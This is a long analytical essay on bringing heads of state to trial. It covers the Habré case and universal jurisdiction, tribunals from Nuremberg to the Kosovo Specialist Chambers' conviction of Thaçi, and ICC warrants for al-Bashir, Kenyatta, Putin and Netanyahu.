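Habré's victims began the case against him. Souleymane Guengueng, an accountant, nearly died in one of Habré's prisons and swore to seek justice if he survived. He gathered testimony from hundreds of other survivors and hid it for years. After Pinochet's arrest showed that a foreign court might act, Chadian campaigners asked Human Rights Watch for help, and in January 2000 a group of survivors filed a complaint in Dakar. A judge indicted Habré within days. That spring Abdoulaye Wade won Senegal's presidency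 and made one of Habré's lawyers an adviser. In July an appeals court dismissed the case because Senegal had never given its courts jurisdiction over torture committed abroad, although the Convention required it to. Senegal's highest court agreed in 2001. That year researchers from Human Rights Watch found the abandoned files of Habré's political police in N'Djamena, Chad's capital, which named more than 1,200 people who had died in detention.

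Other survivors, some of them Belgian citizens, had filed a complaint in Brussels in November 2000. The case survived the 2003 repeal because the new law preserved cases that a judge had already begun investigating if at least one complainant had been Belgian when the case began. From then on, Belgium's legal basis for pursuing Habré was its right to protect its own citizens rather than universal jurisdiction.

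After a Belgian judge issued a warrant in 2005 and a Senegalese court declined to rule on extradition, Wade referred the matter to the African Union. In 2006 the Union told Senegal to try Habré "on behalf of Africa". Senegal changed its law but said it could not start without foreign money. In February 2009 Belgium sued at the International Court of Justice.

Senegal first argued that Belgium had no standing, since none of the victims had been Belgian at the time of the crimes. The judges ruled in July 2012 that any member of the Convention may sue, because all members have an interest in the others' compliance. They also held that the Convention requires prosecution and offers extradition as an alternative. Senegal's lack of money, the referral to the African Union and the rulings of Senegal's own courts did not excuse the delay. The duty covered only torture after June 1987, when the Convention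 took effect for Senegal, but Senegal could also prosecute earlier acts. The court unanimously ordered Senegal to submit Habré's case to prosecutors without further delay if it did not extradite him.

The election of Macky Sall, who had defeated Wade that March, probably mattered more than the judgment, because Sall had already promised a trial. But the ruling made the promise harder to abandon, and a month later Senegal and the African Union agreed to set up the special chambers. Their budget was only about €8.6 million, and the largest contributor was Chad, where Idriss Déby was still president.

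The trial opened in July 2015. Habré refused to recognize the court, and guards had to carry him in. The judges appointed lawyers for him and gave them 45 days to prepare. More than 90 witnesses testified. On 30 May 2016 the judges sentenced him to life in prison for crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture. It was the first time that the courts of one country had convicted another country's former ruler of human rights crimes. In April 2017 the appeal judges upheld the sentence but reversed a finding that he had personally raped a prisoner, because the indictment had not included the charge. They also awarded more than 7,000 victims about €125 million. Habré died in Dakar in August 2021, after catching Covid-19, before the victims had received any of the money.

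Déby commanded Habré's army during part of the repression. He remained president of Chad until his death in April 2021, and no court ever charged him.

### The cases now open

The retreats in Belgium and Spain did not end universal jurisdiction. Langer and Eason counted 18 completed trials in the decade to 2007 and 34 in the decade after it. They attribute the rise partly to specialist war crimes units in police forces and prosecutors' offices, new laws that countries passed on joining the International Criminal Court, and the arrival of refugees who had witnessed or committed crimes.

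TRIAL International, a Geneva organization that works with victims of such crimes, published the latest count in its *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026), which covers 86 cases in 20 countries, with 34 new cases and 23 convictions in 2025. FIDH, a partner federation, puts the total at 91 in its announcement of the same survey, *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026). The number of countries has risen, but the other figures fell from the year before, although both publications describe the figures as rising year by year. FIDH's *Universal jurisdiction annual review* (2025) had reported 95 cases, and TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2025* (2025) had reported 36 new cases and 27 convictions. The survey also includes cases in which the suspect or a victim was a citizen of the prosecuting country, so it overstates the number of universal jurisdiction cases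 in the strict sense.

The suspects in custody are mostly of low or middle rank. In 2022 a German court gave a life sentence to Anwar Raslan, a Syrian colonel who ran interrogations at a Damascus prison before he defected and received asylum. A Case Western Reserve University bulletin (2026) lists a Reuters report that Germany has charged another suspected Syrian intelligence agent with murder in one of Assad's jails. The most senior recent defendant in France was Roger Lumbala, a former Congolese minister who had led an armed group. In December 2025 a Paris court sentenced him to 30 years for complicity in crimes against humanity. According to *The Roger Lumbala Trial* (Baleynaud, 2026), no national court had previously convicted anyone of atrocities in the Second Congo War, which ended in 2003.

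French judges have also pursued people of much higher rank, but only in their absence. Besides the warrants for Assad, a Paris court in May 2024 sentenced three senior Syrian officials to life in prison, including Ali Mamlouk, Assad's security chief. The court had jurisdiction because the victims were dual French-Syrian nationals.

### The charge of selectivity

Critics say that national courts pursue only the weak and friendless, and some say that European prosecutors go looking for Africans. *Coming to a Courtroom Near You* (2026), a law review article, reports that 45.9% of universal jurisdiction trials between 1961 and 2017 had African defendants. Langer and Eason reply that most complaints were against people from outside Africa, and that most of the Africans tried were already citizens or residents of the country that tried them. This is a good answer to the claim about Africans, but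 it does not explain why prosecutors passed over so many complaints against other people.

The charge is stronger when it concerns power. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Selective Justice* observes that the most likely defendants are now exiles and asylum seekers who were on the losing side of a conflict and whose opponents are willing to help foreign prosecutors. Belgium convicted Rwandans from the side that lost in 1994 and dropped the complaint against Kagame, who led the winning side. Langer and Eason accept that such trials reflect who happened to emigrate rather than how serious each side's crimes were.

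Defenders of these trials can answer that a murderer is not wronged when another murderer goes free, and that Lumbala's victims had nowhere else to go. The trials also seem genuine, since courts acquitted five of the 32 defendants in Langer's first survey outright and another ten on some charges. These points justify each trial, but they do not show that the trials together will deter a ruler with a strong army and a powerful ally. Langer concludes that universal jurisdiction will never substantially close the gap in accountability.

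Making the system less selective is difficult because the features that made Belgian and Spanish law impartial also led to its repeal. Victims could name anyone, and judges did not have to consider the diplomatic consequences. Where ministers or prosecutors could block a case, as in Germany, the law lasted longer but reached fewer powerful people. Partial enforcement is better than none for the victims who get a trial, but governments should not present it as equal justice.

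*The US is betting against international law*, a 2026 opinion article in The Jakarta Post, offers a more optimistic reply, arguing that "power is transient" and citing Pinochet's arrest. That is true of individual rulers, but the American cases show its limits. George H. W. Bush had been out of office for ten years when the Iraqis filed their complaint, and Gonzales had left government by 2009, but the United States still protected them.

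A state can also stop protecting its former officials. In 1997 Spanish police arrested Adolfo Scilingo, a retired Argentine naval officer who had described how the navy threw drugged prisoners out of aircraft into the sea. Argentina refused to send evidence and insisted that only its own courts could try him. By the time his trial began in December 2004, a new Argentine government supported the prosecution. Spain's Supreme Court later capped his prison term at 25 years.

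## International tribunals for deposed leaders, from Nuremberg to Kosovo

A government that tries another country's former ruler in its own courts faces any retaliation alone, as Belgium did in 2003. Governments that create a court together share that risk, but they still need custody of the accused. The first joint attempt to try a fallen ruler failed because the governments involved could not get custody of him.

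### The Kaiser and the Dutch government

Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany lost his throne in a revolution on 9 November 1918, two days before the armistice, and crossed into the neutral Netherlands the next morning. In Article 227 of the Treaty of Versailles, the Allies said that five judges, from the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan, would try him. The charge was "a supreme offence against international morality and the sanctity of treaties", which was not a crime under any existing law. Two American lawyers on the commission that studied the question, including Secretary of State Robert Lansing, had opposed a trial because they thought a head of state answered only to his own country.

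In January 1920 the Allies asked the Dutch government to hand over Wilhelm II, the former German emperor. The Dutch replied that they had not signed the Treaty of Versailles and that their country had always given refuge to the losers of foreign conflicts. The Allies protested, asked again and gave up. Wilhelm lived in a country house at Doorn until he died in 1941. Although he had lost power, the Allies would have had to coerce a neutral state to get him, and they did not think a trial justified that.

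### Official position is no defence

When the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union signed the charter of the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg on 8 August 1945, the Allies already held most of the surviving German leaders. Under Article 7, a defendant's official position, even as head of state, neither freed him from responsibility nor reduced his punishment. This ruled out the argument behind functional immunity, that an official act is an act of the state. Robert Jackson, the American chief prosecutor, called the immunity of heads of state "a relic of the doctrine of the divine right of kings". The judges reasoned that officials cannot rely on their state's authority when the state had no power under international law to authorize what they did.

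Article 7 of the Nuremberg Charter barred defendants from using their official position as a defence. The tribunal did not have to decide whether the article also removed the personal immunity of a serving ruler, because the four Allies had taken over the government of Germany and no other authority could claim immunity on its behalf.

Later texts adopted the rule with small changes. The Tokyo tribunal's charter did not mention heads of state, and it let judges treat official position as a reason for a lighter sentence. The Genocide Convention of 1948 requires states to punish "constitutionally responsible rulers" like anyone else. The UN Security Council used wording close to Article 7 of the Nuremberg Charter in the statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, and the founders of the courts for Sierra Leone and Cambodia used similar wording. In Kosovo, the rule appears in Article 16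 of the Assembly of Kosovo's *Law on Specialist Chambers and Specialist Prosecutor’s Office*. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court also has a separate clause on immunity.

### Dönitz, Tojo and the emperor

In his will, Hitler named Admiral Karl Dönitz as Germany's next head of state. Dönitz governed what was left of the country from Flensburg, near the Danish border, until British troops arrested him there on 23 May 1945, about three weeks after Hitler's suicide. Prosecutors charged him mostly over his earlier command of the submarine fleet and then of the whole navy. In October 1946 the Nuremberg judges convicted him of waging aggressive war and of war crimes and gave him ten years in prison, the shortest sentence they imposed.

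General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander of the occupation of Japan, created the International Military Tribunal for the Far East in Tokyo. Its judges came from eleven countries. Hideki Tojo, who was prime minister when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, had resigned in July 1944 as the war turned against Japan. When American soldiers came to arrest him in September 1945, he shot himself in the chest, but doctors saved his life. The tribunal convicted him in November 1948, and he was hanged that December.

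Emperor Hirohito had formally approved the decision to go to war, and Australia wanted to prosecute him. In January 1946 MacArthur cabled Washington that he had found no evidence connecting the emperor with political decisions before the surrender. He added that an indictment would cause such unrest that he might need a million troops. MacArthur was governing through Japanese officials, which was easier with the emperor's cooperation. Prosecutors kept Hirohito's name out of the Tokyo trial as far as they could. When Tojo testified that no Japanese would act against the emperor's will, they arranged for him to correct himself, and a week later he told the court that Hirohito had consented to the war reluctantly.

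Two judges at the Tokyo tribunal objected to Emperor Hirohito's immunity. William Webb of Australia, who presided, wrote that the war had required the emperor's authority and that his immunity should count in favour of the men on trial. Henri Bernard of France wrote that the principal author of the war had escaped prosecution. Hirohito reigned until his death in 1989.

MacArthur may have been right that trying Hirohito would have wrecked the occupation, though nobody ever tested his estimate that a million troops would then be needed. Hirohito had lost his army and his independence, and MacArthur could have arrested him at any time. Losing power was not enough to bring Hirohito to trial, because he was useful to the people who had power over him.

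### Kambanda's guilty plea

Jean Kambanda was prime minister of the government that carried out the genocide of Rwanda's Tutsi in 1994. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel army, defeated his forces that July, and he fled. In November the UN Security Council created a tribunal for Rwanda. The new Rwandan government, which held a seat on the Council, voted against it, partly because the tribunal could not impose the death penalty.

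Kambanda settled in Kenya. In 1995 its president, Daniel arap Moi, threatened to arrest any tribunal staff who came looking for suspects. By 1997 Moi was repairing his relations with Rwanda's new rulers, and that July Kenyan police arrested Kambanda and several others for the tribunal. He pleaded guilty, and in September 1998 the judges gave him a life sentence, the first that any international court had imposed for genocide. He then claimed his plea had been involuntary, but the appeal judges upheld it in 2000.

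### Milošević

The Security Council set up the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993, during the Bosnian war. On 27 May 1999 its prosecutor, Louise Arbour, announced the indictment of Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia, for crimes by his forces in Kosovo. No international tribunal had charged a serving head of state before. NATO had been bombing Yugoslavia for two months, and the authorities in Belgrade were not going to arrest him.

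Milošević lost the presidential election of September 2000, and on 5 October huge crowds forced him to accept the result. The new president, Vojislav Koštunica, regarded the tribunal as a political instrument and opposed sending anyone to it. But the United States had made its aid depend on cooperation with the tribunal by 31 March 2001. That weekend, Serbian police arrested Milošević at his villa on domestic charges after a long standoff. On 28 June the Serbian prime minister, Zoran Đinđić, had him flown to The Hague, although Yugoslavia's constitutional court had just suspended the decree that allowed it. The next day foreign donors pledged about $1.28 billion to Yugoslavia.

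Slobodan Milošević's trial began in February 2002 and covered Kosovo, Croatia and Bosnia in 66 counts. He defended himself, and his heart disease repeatedly interrupted the hearings. He died in his cell on 11 March 2006, a few weeks before the evidence was due to end, so the judges never gave a verdict.

### Taylor

Charles Taylor was president of Liberia, but he was charged with crimes in neighbouring Sierra Leone, where he had supported rebels notorious for cutting off people's hands. Sierra Leone's government and the United Nations created the Special Court for Sierra Leone by agreement in 2002. Its prosecutor, David Crane, obtained an indictment of Taylor in secret in March 2003. He made it public on 4 June, when Taylor was in Ghana for peace talks, and asked Ghana to arrest him. The Ghanaian government let him fly home.

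Under pressure from rebels closing in on the Liberian capital, the United States and other West African governments, Taylor resigned on 11 August and went into exile in Nigeria. President Olusegun Obasanjo refused to give him up to the court but said he would return him to an elected Liberian government if it asked. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf won Liberia's next election and requested his return in March 2006. Taylor disappeared from his villa within days. Nigerian police caught him at the border with Cameroon on 29 March, when Obasanjo was in Washington to meet President George W. Bush.

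The court's appeal judges had meanwhile decided that Taylor's office could not have protected him. They relied on the passage in the Yerodia judgment about "certain international criminal courts" and held that their court was one of them. That is questionable, because Sierra Leone alone could not have removed a Liberian president's immunity, and it is not obvious that it could do so through a treaty with the United Nations to which Liberia had not agreed. The judges answered that the Security Council had asked for the court on behalf of all UN members. Taylor had already resigned by then, so the ruling made no practical difference.

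The Special Court for Sierra Leone moved Charles Taylor's trial from Freetown to The Hague because it feared unrest. In April 2012 the judges convicted him of planning some of the rebels' crimes and of aiding and abetting others, and the next month they sentenced him to 50 years. No international court had convicted a former head of state since Karl Dönitz. The appeal judges upheld Taylor's sentence in 2013, and he is serving it in a British prison.

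### What the indictments achieved before custody

Neither Milošević's indictment nor Taylor's led directly to an arrest. Milošević stayed in office for another 16 months. Taylor's indictment kept him from traveling freely, and he resigned within ten weeks of its publication, but the rebels outside Monrovia are the more obvious reason.

The indictments of Slobodan Milošević and Charles Taylor did not prevent peace in Kosovo or Liberia, although critics had warned that a ruler facing trial would never agree to it. Milošević accepted NATO's terms for Kosovo a week after Louise Arbour announced his indictment, and Liberia's warring parties signed a peace agreement a week after Taylor left the country. Nobody can show that the indictments helped, because NATO's bombing and the siege of Monrovia were also pushing the two men to give way.

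The indictments of Milošević and Taylor mattered more once the two men had lost power. Without an indictment, foreign donors could have asked Belgrade to deal with Milošević, but they could not have insisted that it surrender him to a court. The governments that arranged Taylor's exile had no power to withdraw the charges against him, which were still in force when a new Liberian government took office. Both men were in custody within three years of their fall. Habré, who was first indicted just over nine years after his fall, stayed free for more than 22 years after it. Three cases are too few to prove that early indictments speed up trials, and the United States also wanted Milošević and Taylor tried and put pressure on the countries that held them.

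The timing of Arbour's announcement also had a drawback. She charged Milošević while NATO was at war with him, and she relied on NATO governments for much of her evidence. She justified the timing by saying that the evidence raised doubts about whether he could guarantee any peace deal. This was a fair point, but it made her look like a participant in the negotiations.

### Khieu Samphan and Saddam Hussein

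Khieu Samphan was head of state of Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that caused the deaths of about 1.7 million people between 1975 and 1979. A Vietnamese invasion drove the Khmer Rouge from power in January 1979, but it fought on from the Thai border for almost twenty years, and for much of that time its representatives kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations. When Khieu Samphan surrendered to the government in December 1998, Prime Minister Hun Sen, himself a former Khmer Rouge commander, said that Cambodians should welcome him with flowers, not handcuffs.

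Cambodia and the United Nations agreed in 2003 to create special chambers within the Cambodian courts. Cambodian judges formed the majority but needed the vote of at least one foreign judge to convict. Police arrested Khieu Samphan in 2007, when he was 76. He received life sentences in 2014, for crimes against humanity, and in 2018, for crimes that included genocide against Cambodia's Vietnamese minority. His last appeal failed on 22 September 2022, more than 43 years after he lost power. The chambers convicted only two other people. Hun Sen, whose government included former comrades of some lower-ranking suspects, opposed further cases, and the prosecutions of those suspects never reached trial.

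The trial of Saddam Hussein took much less time. American troops invaded Iraq in March 2003 and captured him near Tikrit that December. Three days before his capture, Iraq's Governing Council, which the occupation authorities had appointed, issued a statute for a special tribunal. The tribunal was a national court with Iraqi judges, so the immunities that limit foreign courts did not apply. Its statute included the Nuremberg rule that official position is no defense. The United Nations refused to help because the tribunal could impose the death penalty.

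The first case concerned the killing of 148 men and boys from the town of Dujail after an attempt on Saddam's life in 1982. Gunmen murdered three defence lawyers during the trial, and the first presiding judge resigned, complaining of political interference. The judges sentenced Saddam to death on 5 November 2006. Appeal judges upheld the sentence on 26 December, and he was hanged on 30 December while witnesses taunted him. A second trial, for genocide against the Kurds, was still in progress and continued without him. The international tribunals were slow, and Milošević died before his trial reached a verdict, but no government could hurry their judges in this way.

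### Thaçi

Hashim Thaçi was a leader of the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), which fought Serbian forces in 1998 and 1999 until NATO bombing made the Serbian forces withdraw. He later became prime minister of Kosovo and then president. In January 2011 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of European states, published a report that accused KLA members of killing prisoners and selling their organs.

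Under pressure from the United States and the European Union, Kosovo's parliament amended the constitution in 2015 and created the Kosovo Specialist Chambers. They belong to Kosovo's court system but sit in The Hague. An international panel selects the judges, and the head of an EU mission appoints them. The law governing the chambers prevents any amnesty from blocking a prosecution for international crimes.

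Thaçi was still president when prosecutors announced charges against him in June 2020. According to the Kosovo Specialist Chambers' case record, *Hashim Thaçi et al*, a judge confirmed the indictment on 26 October and the court published it on 5 November. Thaçi resigned that day, and the prosecutor's officers took him to The Hague.

Thaçi held office when the judge confirmed the charges against him, but he had no power over the prosecutors or the judges. Netanyahu's cabinet, by contrast, could try to dismiss the attorney general. In December 2017, Thaçi's allies in parliament had tried to repeal the law that created the court, but they gave up after warnings from the United States and European governments, on which Kosovo depended for its security and most of its diplomatic support.

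On 16 September 2026 the judges sentenced Hashim Thaçi, Kosovo's former president, to 25 years in prison. Three other former leaders of the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), Jakup Krasniqi, Kadri Veseli and Rexhep Selimi, received 25, 18 and 13 years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Hague court convicts Kosovo’s former President Thaci of war crimes* (2026), the four were convicted of the arbitrary detention of 385 people, the cruel treatment of 49, the torture of 303 and the murder of 96. The presiding judge, Charles Smith, said that having Serbian friends had been enough for the KLA to treat someone as a collaborator. The judges acquitted all four of crimes against humanity because prosecutors had not proved a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

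The convictions in the Thaçi case depend on joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that the Yugoslavia tribunal developed. Under it, people who share a criminal purpose and contribute significantly to it are responsible for the crimes that carry it out, even if others do the killing. Taylor's judges had refused to convict him on this basis because they did not find that he shared the rebels' purpose. In *Flawed, but Forward*, Trampe and Stephan (2026) welcome the Thaçi judgment as a step towards accountability but criticize its broad reading of the doctrine. They also question whether the convictions respect the principle that nobody may be punished under law that did not exist when they acted.

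The defence says that Thaçi did not control the fighters. The Tirana Times' *Kosovo's Hague Verdict* (2026) reports that Wesley Clark, who commanded NATO's forces during the war, and two former senior American officials testified for him, and that his lawyer Pierre-Richard Prosper argues they described a much less centralized KLA. Their evidence would be a strong defence against a charge that he had ordered the killings, but it is weaker against joint criminal enterprise, which does not require command. Smith said that Thaçi had encouraged crimes, promoted people involved in them and failed to punish abuse.

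Both sides have appealed. Their full arguments are due by the end of January 2027, and a law professor quoted in Albeu's *The appeal in The Hague* (2026) expects a judgment in late spring or summer if the deadlines don't change. The appeal judges could increase the sentences as well as reduce them. In an earlier case, they upheld the conviction of another KLA member, Pjetër Shala, but cut his sentence from 18 years to 13. According to Albeu's *After the second ruling, the next deadline for the four*, Thaçi also received 17 months in November 2026 for offences that included attempting to obstruct officials and breaching the secrecy of proceedings. He can appeal against that too.

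In Kosovo, thousands of people protested against the war crimes verdict, and parliament voted to change the court's law. E-International Relations' *Changing the Rules Midway* explains that parliament chose an ordinary law because changing the constitution would take two-thirds of all members and two-thirds of those who hold seats reserved for minorities, including Serbs. Thaçi's party sponsored the amendments, but they have since gone back to parliament because the party had doubts about how they would work. Public support and a friendly majority have not yet freed him, mainly because the court's founders made sure that an ordinary majority could not abolish it.

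### Victors' justice

The oldest complaint against these courts is that the winners of a war set them up to punish the losers. At Nuremberg the winners supplied the judges and wrote the charter after the events. No treaty before the war had made starting a war a crime for which a person could go to prison. The Soviet Union had invaded Poland in September 1939, yet a Soviet judge helped try Germans for the same war. Prosecutors also charged the Germans with massacring Polish officers at Katyn, a crime the Soviet secret police had committed, and the judges left the charge out of their judgment without comment.

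Dönitz benefited from comparison with the Allies. His lawyer showed that Britain had ordered its submarines to sink all ships on sight in the waters off Denmark, and Admiral Chester Nimitz confirmed that American submarines had done the same across the Pacific from the first day of their war. The judges found that Dönitz had broken the rules of submarine warfare but said they had not based his sentence on those breaches. At Tokyo, the Indian judge, Radhabinod Pal, voted to acquit every defendant and suggested that in practice only a lost war is a crime.

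Defenders of Nuremberg reply that the likely alternative was worse, since until the spring of 1945 the British government had favoured shooting the main Nazi leaders without trial. The trial was also a real one, in which much of the evidence came from the Germans' own files and the judges acquitted three of the 22 defendants. Murdering prisoners and civilians was already a crime everywhere, so the complaint that the tribunal applied new law affects the charge of aggressive war much more than the others. These replies are enough to defend most of the convictions, but they do not explain why nobody tried the Allies for their own crimes.

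Later tribunals took most of their judges from countries that had not fought, and some prosecuted both sides. The Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Serbs, Croats, Bosniaks and Kosovo Albanians, and it acquitted Milan Milutinović, who had been president of Serbia under Milošević. The Sierra Leone court charged Sam Hinga Norman, a serving minister in the government that had helped create it, but he died before the verdict. The complaint of victors' justice still holds for the Rwanda tribunal, which had jurisdiction over crimes by the victorious Rwandan Patriotic Front but never charged any of its members. When its prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, investigated them, the Rwandan government obstructed her work, and in 2003 the Security Council replaced her as the tribunal's prosecutor. Del Ponte had also considered NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, which killed about 500 civilians, and decided in 2000 not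 to open an investigation. Her advisers had relied largely on NATO's public statements.

Thaçi's conviction is the best evidence against the simple form of the complaint, since his side won with Western help and Western governments then paid for his trial. Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, still complained of bias, saying that the court had left many crimes against Serbs unpunished. From the opposite side, the American scholar Daniel Serwer, in the Tirana Times, calls the trial "political revenge". Serwer (2026), in *It’s not just the verdict that is unjust*, argues that the court found no evidence of the organ trafficking it was created to investigate, and that the Europeans had spent too much on it to accept acquittals. He offers no evidence that the judges decided in advance, and the acquittals on six of the ten counts suggest that they did not.

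Serwer's argument is stronger on who created the court and whom it could try. The court can try only crimes connected with the Council of Europe's report, which concerned the KLA. That excluded Serbian commanders, although the Yugoslavia tribunal had already convicted six senior Serbian and Yugoslav officials over Kosovo. It also excluded the foreign governments that had dealt with Thaçi. Abrahams (2026), who had testified for the prosecution and so cannot be accused of making excuses for the KLA, writes in *Kosovo's Justice Gap* that those governments and the international forces in Kosovo "largely watched as these crimes took place".

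The winners' local allies can thus end up on trial if the winners stop protecting them. The winners' own leaders have been safer, and no international tribunal has ever tried a leader of any of the Security Council's five permanent members. The Council created the courts for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and any permanent member could have vetoed them.

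## International Criminal Court warrants against sitting leaders

The International Criminal Court can open a case without the Security Council's permission, so a permanent member cannot simply veto one. The court can try crimes committed in any of its 125 member states or by their citizens. The Council can also refer the situation in a non-member state to the court. ICC judges have issued warrants for several serving rulers, including Vladimir Putin of Russia, which is a permanent member of the Council. No government has arrested any of them while they were in power.

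### How a warrant works

A prosecutor seeking an arrest warrant applies to three judges, who at this stage hear only the prosecution. They issue it if they find reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime the court can try, and if an arrest seems necessary to bring him to court, protect the investigation or prevent further crimes. Once the suspect is in custody, the standard of proof rises. Judges send the case to trial only if there are substantial grounds to believe the charges, and trial judges convict only if guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt.

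The court's first warrant for a serving president, Omar al-Bashir of Sudan, shows that a warrant requires less proof than a conviction. In March 2009 judges issued it for war crimes and crimes against humanity in Darfur. They refused to include genocide because the evidence could reasonably be explained without an intent to destroy a people. Appeals judges ruled that this was the test for a conviction, not for a warrant, and a second warrant in July 2010 added genocide. A warrant therefore means that there is a case to answer, but it is a poor guide to whether the prosecution will win.

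The court has no police, so it depends on its members to make arrests. The Rome Statute, its founding treaty, requires members to cooperate fully, but the court can only invite other states to help. If a member lets a wanted person leave, the judges can find that it broke its obligations and refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, the body of member governments. According to the Hindustan Times, the court can do nothing more. If the Security Council referred the situation to the court, the judges can also report to the Council. The Assembly cannot fine or expel a member, and the treaty's only penalty is the loss of a vote for members that fall behind with their dues. A government that receives a wanted president therefore risks a critical finding if it lets him leave and a crisis with his country if it arrests him.

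### Al-Bashir's travels

Sudan was not a member of the court, but the Security Council had referred Darfur to it in 2005. Al-Bashir began travelling soon after the first warrant. In 2009 the African Union told its members not to help arrest him. Over the next eight years he visited Chad, Kenya, Djibouti, Malawi, Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Africa and Uganda, all of them members of the court. Kenya invited him to the ceremony for its new constitution.

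The warrant still made it harder for Omar al-Bashir to travel. Malawi gave up hosting an African Union summit in 2012 because its new president did not want to receive him. In 2013 he left a summit in Nigeria early after activists asked a court to order his arrest. In June 2015 a judge in Pretoria ordered the South African government to keep him in the country while the court considered his arrest, but he flew out from a military airbase before it ruled. South Africa's appeal court later held that the failure to arrest him was unlawful. ICC judges also found in 2017 that South Africa should have arrested him, but did not refer the country to the court's Assembly of States Parties.

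In March 2017 al-Bashir attended an Arab League summit in Jordan, another ICC member. This time the judges did refer the host country. Jordan appealed, arguing that al-Bashir's immunity as a head of state prevented it from arresting him.

### Articles 27 and 98

Jordan's argument depended on two articles of the Rome Statute that seem to conflict. Article 27 repeats the Nuremberg rule that official position is no defence, and adds that immunities do not stop the court from exercising its jurisdiction. Article 98(1), however, bars the court from asking a state to hand someone over if doing so would make that state violate another state's immunity, unless the other state waives it.

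Articles 27 and 98 of the Rome Statute do not conflict when both states are members, because each member gave up its leaders' immunity before the court by accepting Article 27. Sudan was not a member and had not accepted it. If Jordanian police had arrested al-Bashir, they would have been carrying out the court's request, but they would also have been agents of one state seizing the president of another. In the Yerodia case, the International Court of Justice had ruled against Belgium merely for issuing and circulating an arrest warrant for Congo's foreign minister.

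ICC judges gave three different reasons why al-Bashir's immunity did not prevent his arrest. In a 2011 ruling on Malawi, they held that customary law had developed an exception to immunity for international courts. In a 2014 ruling on Congo, they held that the Security Council had implicitly lifted his immunity by ordering Sudan to cooperate. In 2017 they reasoned that the Council's referral had put Sudan in the position of a member state, so Article 27 bound it.

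On 6 May 2019 five appeals judges unanimously ruled against Jordan. They asked whether heads of state had ever had immunity before international courts, rather than whether an exception to it had emerged, and found no practice to show that they had. They concluded that a state violates no immunity by arresting a president at the court's request, so there is none for Article 98 to protect. They also accepted the narrower reasoning about the Council's referral. By three votes to two, they cancelled the referral of Jordan to the Assembly and the Council because the lower judges had treated South Africa more leniently.

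The main criticism is that states cannot give a court powers that they do not have. No member could have tried Sudan's serving president in its own courts, so it is hard to see how members could acquire that power by signing a treaty with one another. Critics add that the absence of earlier claims to immunity proves little, since there were hardly any international courts in which to make them. Defenders reply that the immunity exists to stop equal states from judging one another, and that an international court is not a state. This is a good reason for judges in The Hague to disregard immunity, but a weaker one for police in Amman, who work for a state.

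The appeals judges could have decided the case on the Council's referral alone. Their broader ruling became important later, because the Council has not referred Ukraine or Gaza to the court, and Russia and the United States would veto any attempt.

### Al-Bashir after his fall

Al-Bashir had been out of power for 25 days at the time of the Jordan judgment. Sudan's generals had overthrown him on 11 April 2019 and imprisoned him in Khartoum. A Sudanese court convicted him of corruption that December, and another began trying him for the 1989 coup that had brought him to power. The civilian cabinet that governed alongside the generals agreed in August 2021 to hand him to the ICC, but he has never appeared in The Hague. The army seized full power in October 2021. In April 2023 it went to war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary force that had grown out of the Darfur militias, and it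 later moved al-Bashir out of the capital.

Al-Bashir had no serious claim to immunity after he lost his office and his army, but the men who held him had reasons not to hand him over. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, who led the 2021 coup, had served as a commander in Darfur, and a public trial would have examined what the army did there. The court has tried only one person for the crimes in Darfur, Ali Kushayb, a militia leader who gave himself up in the Central African Republic in 2020 and received a 20-year sentence in 2025.

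### The Kenyatta case

The court did not need a warrant for Uhuru Kenyatta, because he obeyed the summons its judges issued in 2011, when he was Kenya's deputy prime minister. Prosecutors accused him of helping to organize attacks by a gang, the Mungiki, in the violence that killed more than 1,100 people after the country's 2007 election. He won the presidency in March 2013. His running mate, William Ruto, was a former opponent who faced charges over the same violence, and the two campaigned against the court as foreign interference.

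That October the African Union declared that no serving African head of state should have to appear before an international court. In November the ICC's members took the smaller step of changing the rules so that judges could excuse an accused person with "extraordinary public duties" from attending his trial. Meanwhile the case weakened as witnesses withdrew or admitted to lying, and prosecutors complained that the government was withholding phone and financial records. They dropped the charges against Kenyatta in December 2014. In 2016 judges found that Kenya had failed to cooperate and referred it to the Assembly. Ruto's case ended the same year, and one of the judges blamed interference with witnesses. Ruto became president in 2022.

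Kenyatta's power does not fully explain why the case against him failed. Christine Van den Wyngaert, one of his ICC judges, who had dissented as Belgium's appointed judge in the Yerodia case, criticized the prosecutors in 2013 for negligence in checking whether their evidence was reliable. Even so, the case shows that a ruler can deny a court evidence as well as custody, since most of the witnesses and documents were in the country he governed.

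### Putin

On 17 March 2023, ICC judges issued warrants for Putin and his children's rights commissioner, Maria Lvova-Belova, over the unlawful deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. Russia is not a member of the court, but Ukraine had accepted its jurisdiction over crimes on Ukrainian territory. Putin did not travel to a summit in Johannesburg that August, which spared South Africa another dispute like the one over al-Bashir.

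In September 2024 Vladimir Putin visited Mongolia, his first trip to a member state since the warrant, and received a guard of honour. Mongolia's government pointed out that it depended on its neighbours for almost all its fuel. The next month the judges found that Mongolia had broken its obligations by not arresting him, and repeated that immunity is "not opposable before the ICC, and no waiver is required". Tajikistan, also a member, received him in October 2025 and again in 2026. On 20 November 2026 it gave notice that it was leaving the court, according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026). Withdrawal takes effect only after a year, so Tajikistan will have a duty to arrest him if he returns before late 2027.

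### Netanyahu

ICC judges issued the warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, who was already on trial in Israel for corruption, on 21 November 2024. It alleges the war crimes of starving civilians as a method of warfare and directing attacks against them, and the crimes against humanity of murder, persecution and other inhumane acts. He denies the allegations. Israel is not a member of the court, so the judges based its jurisdiction on the membership of Palestine, which joined in 2015. In April 2025 appeals judges told the lower panel to reconsider Israel's challenge to the court's jurisdiction, but the warrant stayed in force.

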